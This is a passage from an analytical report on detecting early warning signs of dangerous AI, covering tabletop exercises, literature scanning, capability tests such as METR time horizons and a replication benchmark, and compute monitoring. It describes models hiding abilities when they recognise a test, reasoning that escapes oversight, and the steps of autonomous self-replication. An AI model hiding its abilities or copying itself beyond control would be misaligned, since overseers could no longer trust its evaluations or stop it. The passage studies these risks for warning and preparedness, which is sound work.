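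An analyst might well have put both indicators on a list, but neither settled much, because participants still had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to assess such things for itself. They also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they had different ideas of what AGI was. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to the first country to reach it wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

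They also disagreed because they had different values. People who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those who worried most about the dangers of AI to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The same warning could therefore lead one official to accelerate AI development and another to look for a way to slow it. Better evidence about the company's model might have shown whether the company's claim was true, but it would not have settled which danger mattered more.

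This supports RAND's doubt that people can agree on a response in advance, at least for an event as vague as "a company claims AGI". It also supports Karnofsky's view, because a crisis is a bad time to start arguing about definitions. A narrower sign with an agreed test, such as a model that can guide an amateur through a defined laboratory task, would leave less to argue about.

RAND has since run other scenarios in its *Infinite Potential* series. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of one called Robot Insurgency. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Girven writes that the goal of the series is "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises help find gaps in what officials know, but they can't reproduce the pressure officials would face from companies,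 voters and allies in a real crisis meeting. A further series could give half the groups an agreed response beforehand and include some false alarms, to test whether a prepared plan helps officials act sooner and how often it leads them to act when they shouldn't.

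## What research literature reveals, and what it hides

The cheapest way to look for many warning signs of dangerous AI is to read what researchers publish. A large share of AI papers appear online, free, as soon as they are finished, but their quantity makes them hard to keep up with. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of AI papers posted each month was doubling roughly every 23 months. If that pace continued, a team that needed ten people to read every new paper would need about 370 people a decade later. Analysts therefore have to choose what to read, either by asking experts to nominate developments or by having software search the literature.

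### How a horizon scan works

Conservation scientists started an annual horizon scan in 2009 because they were embarrassed at having missed the environmental costs of biofuels. They hadn't discussed those costs when President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels in 2006 and the European Union adopted similar policies. The costs became apparent only much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) thought that conservationists might have foreseen the problem if they had been looking. The problem also emerged in stages. Engineers had developed the technology decades earlier, then commercial crops followed, and political support came last.

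Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the current procedure:

1. The 26 participants consulted about 700 people, and each participant submitted two to five issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. This produced 96 issues, which the organisers cut to 88 by merging duplicates and removing six that were out of scope.
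2. Each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and possible impact.
3. The participants met to discuss 35 of the highest-ranked issues. The organisers normally dropped any issue that more than 55% of the group had already heard of. Before the meeting, each participant investigated four or five issues that other people had submitted.
4. Participants scored each issue again after discussing it, and the 15 with the highest median ranks made the published list.

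Private scoring makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway the group, and using the median score limits the effect of a single enthusiast. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland write in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* that organisers usually assign issues to people who aren't experts in them, hoping for fewer preconceptions. They also found that participants drift towards well-known topics unless the chair is firm.

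A scan of AI research could use the same steps, but its organisers should probably ask for combinations from the start. The conservation scan collects issues one at a time. Its organisers noticed only when discussing the final list of 15 issues that two of them, tiny AI models for cheap devices and fast low-power optical chips, might together make it affordable to monitor wildlife over large areas. An AI scan could require each participant to submit at least one pair of methods from different fields and say what a system with both could do.

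### The scan's record after ten years

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed what had happened to each of the 15 topics from the first scan. The team also counted how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned each topic, and asked experts to score how far its importance had changed.

| Development since 2009 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
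| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five successes included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. They were also identified early, since 77% of the conservation organisations surveyed in 2010 hadn't heard of the microplastics issue. This is a good result for an exercise that cost at most £9,000 a year.

It is harder to say how much of the success came from the method. Nobody checked what happened to the issues participants submitted but voted down. If two-thirds of those also grew, the scoring added little. The review also didn't count misses, which would matter most to an analyst of catastrophic risk. Wintle and colleagues say somebody still needs to count them.

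Scans may also repeat specialists' warnings more often than they identify new dangers. The 2026 list includes mirror molecules and the risk of mirror life, but the participants made their selections in September 2025, nine months after biologists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. The scan could still have informed conservationists who hadn't seen that warning. A scan published in 2016 listed artificial superintelligence, which was already a subject of public argument.

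### Software that looks for growing fields

In September 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced a programme to automate this kind of search, called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). According to IARPA's *FUSE* (2011), its basic hypothesis was that an emerging technology leaves traces in public papers and patents. Software would read these documents in English and Chinese, flag technical terms that seemed to be taking off, and show analysts the evidence for each.

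FUSE ran until 2017, and its hardest problem was deciding what counted as success. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by the programme's founding manager, Dewey Murdick, describes how researchers tried comparing the software's rankings with experts' opinions and with how often people later used the terms. Small numbers distorted the growth rates, since a topic that goes from two papers to eight has quadrupled but may not be important. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the data used to train the software.

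After consulting potential users, the FUSE programme set a minimum standard. At least a third of the nominated terms should become prominent, and the nominations should include at least half of all the terms that become prominent. If 100 terms became prominent, a list of 150 that included 50 of them would just pass. This standard is somewhat higher than three-day forecasts of extreme weather usually reach. Klavans and colleagues then tested their method on about 100,000 clusters of related papers, predicting which would grow exceptionally over the next three years. The method beat the FUSE standard in six of nine broad fields, and in ten of the eleven disciplines within computing.

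Three years would be a generous lead time for AI, but the standard suits a research funder better than a warning analyst. The list of 150 includes 100 false alarms and omits 50 items that belonged on it. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the misses do ten times as much harm as the false alarms, so a warning analyst should want a much longer list. Growth is also a poor measure of danger, since research on AI memory could triple just because AI office assistants need it.

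Forecasters rarely publish assessments of their own lists of emerging topics. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) found no such assessments from commercial providers or public programmes, and only one in academic work that fixed its criteria in advance and then judged them on later data. That study, by Khanbayov and Kurban, was correct for 27% of the topics it flagged, compared with a base rate of 13.5% among all topics. The flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which is useful but lower than the ratio of 4 for the hypothetical indicator used earlier.

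In Gracia's own test, his software picked 20 medical topics a year for six past years, and 85 of the 120 at least tripled their yearly number of papers within three years, to 100 or more. The software chose from a shortlist of promising candidates, so the fairer comparison is with random picks from that shortlist. Those would have produced about 27 successes, which makes the software about three times better than chance. It looks nearly 50 times better when compared with random picks from every topic in the database, which would have produced about two. Gracia, who works for a company, developed the software knowing which topics had succeeded and hasn't published how it works. His forecasts of the future, which he will start to score in 2029, will be a better test.

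Patents are a slower source. *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain*, a 2024 survey, describes models that identified emerging technologies with a precision of about 70% in one study and 77% in another. But patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after it is filed. A government that needs 18 months to respond to a warning, as in the earlier example, would have to start when the inventor applied to be ready by publication.

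### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

Growth forecasts treat each field separately. Some newer methods look for fields that are coming together, which is closer to measuring convergence. AUGUR, a method that Gracia reviews, finds existing computer science topics that researchers are combining at an increasing pace and predicts that a new topic will emerge from them. In its best early years, 86% of its predictions were right, but it did worse in later years.

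Link prediction is narrower in scope. It tries to predict which two ideas researchers will next study together. Krenn and colleagues extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers published from 1992 to 2020. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper. The task was to predict which unlinked pairs would become linked within a few years.

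Suppose there are only four concepts: memory, planning, software tools and network intrusion. They make six possible pairs. Published papers already link planning with memory, planning with software tools, and software tools with network intrusion. A simple method scores each remaining pair by counting the concepts linked to both of its members.

| Pair with no joint paper | Concepts linked to both | Score |
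|---|---|---|
| Memory and software tools | Planning | 1 |
| Planning and network intrusion | Software tools | 1 |
| Memory and network intrusion | None | 0 |

If a paper on memory and software tools comes out next year, the forecast will have done fairly well, because it ranked that pair joint first. The paper will also raise the score for memory and network intrusion from 0 to 1, because both will then be linked to software tools in the network.

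The usual measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that a pair that becomes linked ranks above one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. In the example, the correct pair tied with one pair and ranked above the other, so the AUC is 1.5 out of 2, or 75%. Guessing would score 50%. The best methods Krenn and colleagues tested gave a machine-learning model a large set of hand-picked measurements of this kind. On the real network, these methods reached 93%, and above 99.5% when predicting pairs that would appear together in at least three papers. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) attempted the harder task of predicting which new pairs would have a high impact, and reached 94.8%.

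These figures make the method sound more useful to an analyst than it would be, because only 1% to 3% of the unlinked pairs became linked. If 200,000 of 10 million unlinked pairs will become linked, a method with an AUC of 93% could flag 67% of those 200,000 and 5% of the rest. That would give 134,000 correct predictions and 490,000 wrong ones, so only about one flagged pair in five would be right, and nobody could investigate them all.

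### A joint paper and a working system

Even a perfect forecast of which research topics will appear together in papers would be little help in judging whether anyone can build a dangerous system. A paper reporting that a planning method failed to help with network intrusion would link the two topics just as a report of success would, and so would a survey that mentioned both in passing.

Each link also joins only two concepts, so in the example, six separate papers could link all six pairs while no system had more than two of the abilities. A method that predicts when concepts will first appear together can also miss danger from familiar pairs. Memory and planning have probably appeared together in abstracts for decades, but much better versions of each could still make the combination dangerous. An engineer could also combine three published methods in a weekend without publishing the result.

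Materials research shows the same gap between attention and success. Gracia describes a study in which software read 3.3 million abstracts and picked materials that might turn heat into electricity. Its top 50 candidates were eight times as likely as a random material to be *studied* for that purpose within five years, and three times as likely as materials in a fairer comparison group. Laboratory tests were still needed to show whether they worked well.

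Link prediction might be more useful for choosing what to test. An analyst could start with 30 abilities that matter for a particular danger, which make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. That is too many to build, but software could rank the combinations by how close researchers seem to be to making them, and evaluators could try the top 20. They should also try some low-ranked combinations. AUC is an average over all pairs, so a method could score 93% and still rank the few dangerous ones too low, especially if nobody expects them.

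### What Flyorov saw in the journals

It can also be informative when papers on a subject stop appearing. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In 1942, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he came across some recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he noticed articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and keeping their results secret, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

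He was right. American physicists had been voluntarily holding papers back. APS News (2024) reports that in March 1946 the editor of *Physical Review* finally sent a group of them for publication, with a list of 18 letters to the editor. He was still nervous enough to give the president of the American Physical Society a chance to stop them.

Flyorov could infer something from the missing papers because he knew the field and how much it should have been publishing. The war had moved many physicists to other military work, such as radar, but that would have reduced papers on other subjects too. Commercial competition couldn't explain much, because hardly anyone was selling anything based on fission. Several laboratories had also stopped publishing at once, which was unlikely unless they had agreed to. An earlier attempt at such an agreement had failed in 1939, when a French group published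 its results after the physicist Leo Szilard had asked it not to.

His inference gave about three years' warning of the first American test, in July 1945, but it couldn't show how far the Americans had got or which method they were using. Stalin also had intelligence reports of the secret British and American work. The Wilson Center attributes the small Soviet programme that began in late 1942 or early 1943 both to those reports and to pressure from Soviet scientists.

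### Reading silence from AI companies

AI companies have become more secretive too. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and how it was trained, citing competition and safety. Google had given a competitor a key component for free, which is enough to explain why a company might stop publishing.

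Commercial secrecy therefore makes general silence weak evidence of danger. Suppose that 90% of companies on course to build a dangerous system would stop publishing their best methods, and that 80% of other leading companies would too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so if a company had a 2% chance of being on course to build such a system, its silence would raise that chance only to 2.2%. Flyorov's reasoning doesn't work in a field where most companies would go silent for commercial reasons anyway.

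A halt in publishing on one narrow topic might be more informative than a broader one. If several companies kept publishing on planning and coding but all stopped publishing on, say, how models could copy themselves to other machines, competition would be a less convincing explanation, since few customers want that ability. The companies could still have a harmless reason, such as an agreement not to help attackers, much like the one the physicists made. An analyst would have reason to ask what the companies had found, and their own staff could probably answer.

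Noticing a gap in publication also takes time. If a company's papers on a subject appear at random, at an average of one a month, there is only a 5% chance of three months without one. If the average is one every six months, the chance is 61%, and the analyst has to wait 18 months for an equally unlikely gap. By then there might be little time left to respond. The analyst would also have to count blog posts and the safety documents that companies release about their models. Otherwise, a company that had only changed where it publishes would seem to have stopped publishing. The safety documents can also come late, as GPT-4o's did.

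### Who can use open research

Analysts can see published components, and anyone else can use them. Don Swanson, who pioneered the search for undiscovered connections in medical papers, showed how easily such connections can go unnoticed. Gracia explains that one set of articles may establish that A affects B, and another that B affects C, while nobody has written that A might affect C. A dangerous combination of AI methods could go unnoticed in the literature for years in the same way, and the first person to find it might be an attacker.

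Secrecy would keep the newest methods from attackers, but it would also hide them from outside analysts. Which effect matters more depends on the danger. If a small group builds its system from published methods, openness at least lets analysts see the parts, although it doesn't reveal the group. Papers are less help with a loss of control inside a company. A paper's date shows only that a method existed by then, and the company may have combined its methods in an unreleased model long before it describes any of them.

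Analysts who search for dangerous combinations face the same choice about their own results, since a public list would also tell attackers what to try. They could borrow a method from Gracia, who publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of each list of forecasts, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. He plans to reveal the contents when he can score them. A government team that did this with its predictions about AI would build a record that outsiders could eventually check. To warn anyone in the meantime, the team would still have to show the list privately to officials and the companies concerned.

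## What tests of AI models can warn of

An analyst with a list of dangerous combinations can have somebody build and test them. Some tests measure a single ability, such as memory, while others give a model a whole job and record whether it finishes. Tests of single abilities could warn earlier, since a model may have most of the abilities that a dangerous skill requires before it has the skill itself. They are useful as warnings only if scores on those abilities predict how well a model performs the full skill.

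### Scores for single abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts its method from the testing of people. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores ten broad abilities, weighted equally, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The paper describes tasks, such as remembering the gist of a story, on which anyone can score a model by hand, rather than a fixed set of questions that a company could train its model to answer.

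| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

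The paper scored only these two OpenAI models, and newer models have since overtaken both. The separate scores are more useful for warning than the total because they show which ability is missing. A model with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 in total, the same as a model slightly weak at all ten.

Even the separate scores are an uncertain guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, yet it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. A model can work with all the information from a job of that length at once, so it may not need long-term memory. A month-long intrusion would probably require long-term memory or a good system of notes. Hendrycks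 and colleagues don't present their score as a direct predictor of automation.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test can give some indication of abilities it doesn't cover. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using research on human testing. A model that scores ten points for mathematics and none for storing memories is a reason not to assume that AI models follow the human pattern.

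The UK government's AI Security Institute started instead from a particular danger, autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines and keeps running without human help. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, divides this into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own files, installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 families, or nine when only the hardest tasks counted. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

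A model passed a task family if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts meets that standard, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 52%. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has an ability at all, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model could complete one task after another.

### Ten steps in a row

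If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of completing the job is:

*P* = *pⁿ*

Ten steps at 90% succeed together only 35% of the time. At 99%, they succeed about 90% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

It is better to track a model's error rate than its success rate, because a rise in success from 90% to 99% looks small but means a tenth as many mistakes. Suppose a model fails 10% of the steps in a 100-step job, and its error rate halves every six months. Its chance of finishing the job is practically zero at the start, 0.6% after six months, 8% after a year, 28% after 18 months and 53% after two years. Someone who tested the steps would see steady progress throughout, while someone who tested only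 the whole job would probably see nothing for the first six months, then what looked like a sudden leap.

A jump in performance can also be real. Suppose an engineer leaves the model unchanged but adds a program that notices each failed step and lets the model try again. If the second try is as good as the first and independent of it, the success rate for each step rises from 90% to 99%, and for the ten-step job from 35% to 90%. A new orchestrator could improve a group of familiar agents in the same way.

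The calculation rests on a weak assumption, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures were therefore not random, and trying again would not have fixed them. Without independence, ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time can all succeed together anywhere from 0% of the time, if every attempt fails at exactly one step, to 90%, if all the failures fall in the same attempts.

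Testers can't use a model's scores on separate steps to predict whether it can do a whole job unless they also run some complete jobs to learn how failures cluster. A few dozen runs might be enough to show whether one step, such as passing an identity check, is keeping the model from finishing the job. That step would be the one to watch, though a criminal might hire a person to do it.

### METR's time horizon

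METR's best-known measure uses whole tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's guess.
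2. The AI model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

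For misuse, the long tasks that a model usually fails may matter more. The same imaginary model completes one in ten 72-hour tasks. A company wouldn't hire a programmer who failed that often, but that success rate might be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work by itself. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The people METR hires are new to the task, so one that takes them eight hours might take an employee who knew the code much less time.

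*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days (seven months) historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 revision, estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by late November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person a working week. At that rate, models would be able to finish a month-long project, the danger level used earlier, in about seven months.

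Even forecasters who knew the measure well had trouble predicting it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40, about a working week. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours by December, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains. The two forecasts are only roughly comparable because METR changed its tasks in between, but she seems to have been too cautious in January and may have overcorrected in March.

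### Why very long tasks are hard to measure

METR ran short of hard tasks. Most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR (2026) had added longer ones in January, but the newest models could already do most of the expanded set. Of its 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. With so few harder tasks left, METR could barely distinguish a model with a 12-hour time horizon from a much stronger one, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

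Tests with longer tasks are expensive because people have to do the tasks too. If three people each attempted 50 month-long tasks, they would need 24,000 hours in total, or about twelve years of full-time work. Newer models would have come out before they finished. Testers can instead estimate how long people would take, but the estimates add errors.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but that is only about four months of progress at the recent rate.

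*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a forecast that failed much faster. The forecast covered tasks that a model completes without writing out its reasoning, which matter because people who oversee models often read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think GPT-6 Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but they can't be much more precise because their test is nearly too easy for the model.

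The same proportional increase in time horizon on METR's chart also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If there is another range somewhere beyond 40 hours where longer tasks are little harder for AI, time horizons could rise through it quickly, and a warning based on a constant doubling time would come late.

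Cotra notes that a person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a project lasting months can usually be split into smaller jobs for different people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs, some of them might act as managers and divide up a project of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. It could still work for many software projects, and perhaps for a long computer intrusion, where finding a way in, stealing passwords and searching files are fairly separate jobs.

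Tests that use tidy tasks may also overstate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed in their own work. Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of job, but dividing by a fixed number such as 33 wouldn't correct for it, because Naam also found that the gap was growing.

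Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks to its tests, and some that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, which helps to explain why coding has improved faster than judgement. Hackers can usually tell whether a password worked, so tasks that a computer can check may be the better guide to the danger of AI hacking.

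### Mathematics as a test of foresight

In mathematics the outcome is known, so we can compare it with what people expected beforehand. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how dozens of open problems were solved within a few months in 2026, some by AI and others by people with a great deal of help from AI. Only a few years earlier, people had mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers.

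There had been signs in how models did on mathematics tests. In mid-2024, they still found high-school mathematics difficult. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By the end of that year, AI was solving problems designed to be solvable only by top experts. The research group Epoch AI then began using unsolved problems as a test, partly because nobody could leak the answers. When it launched the test on its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI judged it likely that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved.

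That warning was correct and came several months ahead, but it gave no date or quantity. Epoch AI also found the first successes hard to interpret. AI had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it wasn't clear how important these were or how hard anyone had tried to solve them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on an online list of Erdős's problems changed status from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Before the wave, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that an Olympiad gold medal was a good baseline for what to expect of the best models. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treated it as settled that AI could make highly significant contributions to research.

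Even then, the scores looked modest. Around August, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that AI had solved 3 of Epoch AI's 50 open problems, mostly the less interesting ones. He or she guessed that OpenAI's models were solving at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company tried.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, fully solved 63% of the 372, and solved special cases of another 27%. Full solutions were therefore about 6% of the problems tried, the same rate as the test score of 3 in 50. The match is partly luck, since the problems differed and the models may have too. The modest score was a fair guide to how often AI would succeed, but it couldn't show that someone would make 4,000 attempts, with each result costing very roughly $100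 to $1,000.

Mathematicians were still astonished. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of one result as "complete science fiction". It concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis says that certain points all lie on one line, and OpenAI's model proved that none of them lie in the outer parts of the strip around that line. On 20 November, 45 days after OpenAI's release, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the hypothesis itself. An analyst who had listed the weaker result as a precursor would have had about six weeks' warning. The Olympiad medals came almost fifteen months before OpenAI's release, but in 2025 it would have been hard to argue that a school contest foretold such results.

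A low success rate is less reassuring in computer security than in mathematics. If a system breaks into only 6% of the networks it attacks, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of getting into at least one network out of 100. Testers should therefore report what each attempt costs as well as the success rate.

### Saturated tests and hidden abilities

A test is saturated when most models get nearly full marks, so it can no longer show which model is stronger. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years, and that test questions have leaked into the data companies use for training. They recommend writing new questions every month and keeping some secret. This is practical for short questions, but for month-long tasks, testers may have to rely more on testing parts of the task, or on problems nobody has solved.

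Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that a model has. Cotra notes that when Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, AI agents were completing some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would have taken a person weeks or months. Better instructions and tools could therefore reveal far more ability than the standard test did. An evaluation takes METR at least a week or two, while users have months to find out what works.

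A model failing a test is weaker evidence than a model passing one, because testers can overlook an ability the model has. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and testers would overlook the ability 30% of the time. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls only to about 3%. Testers can reduce this error by giving the model the best tools available and by setting the alarm below the level of ability they fear.

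The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, mentioned earlier, reviews studies in which models hid their abilities. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are affected most, because a model that behaves well under observation may behave differently elsewhere. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) also warn in *The Singapore Consensus* that tests of an AI's values can give very different results depending on simple details of their design. Tests of ability are more reliable, because a model can pretend to fail but can't prove a theorem or break into a network by pretending.

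One way to check whether a model is holding back on a test is to train it briefly on the task, rewarding success. If its score rises by more than so little training could explain, it was probably holding back. Outside testers usually can't do this with a company's most advanced model, because it requires access to the model itself, not just its answers.

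## What chips, data centres and staff reveal

Outsiders can rarely test a company's unreleased models, but they can photograph its buildings and trace some of what it buys. Nuclear detection depends heavily on such evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium gives off detectable emissions or needs a large plant, while a state can finish the weapon in small laboratories. Monitors therefore concentrate on the nuclear material, with the mixed results described earlier.

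A few people with a few computers can invent an AI method, and their work is hard to see. A company needs a data centre only later, when it uses the method to train a large model.

| Trace | Nuclear weapons | AI research | Large-scale AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Uranium or plutonium | A few chips, code and data | Tens of thousands of chips or more |
| Buildings | Reactors and enrichment plants, some of them small | Any office | Large halls with cooling equipment outside |
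| Energy | Huge for older enrichment methods, low for centrifuges | About as much as a home car charger | Up to as much as a small city |
| Purchases | Rotors, magnets, special alloys | Ordinary or rented computers | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
| Specialists | Nuclear scientists and engineers | A small team | Researchers, builders and data-centre staff |
| Tests | An explosion that distant instruments can detect | Nothing visible from outside | Nothing visible from outside |

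Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium for nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The comparison is limited because a state needs more plutonium for every bomb, while anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them without buying another chip.

### Inventions made on eight chips

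*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computing power researchers had used to develop 36 methods for training language models. All 36 were used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. About half needed no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together use roughly 8 kilowatts.

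Developing Google's transformer design took only one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. Developing methods for coordinating many chips tends to take more hardware. ZeRO, one such method, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight H100s in the world. The amount of hardware used to develop new AI methods has slightly more than doubled each year. If that continues, a typical new method will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028.

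These figures probably understate what the research used. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method, which leaves out failed attempts and most later checks on larger models. The figures also exclude companies that keep their methods secret, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of these researchers had no need to limit how many chips they used, and might have managed with fewer if they had to hide their work.

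### Gains that appear only at scale

An earlier study estimated that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where that gain came from. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. At small scale, all the improvements they tested together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

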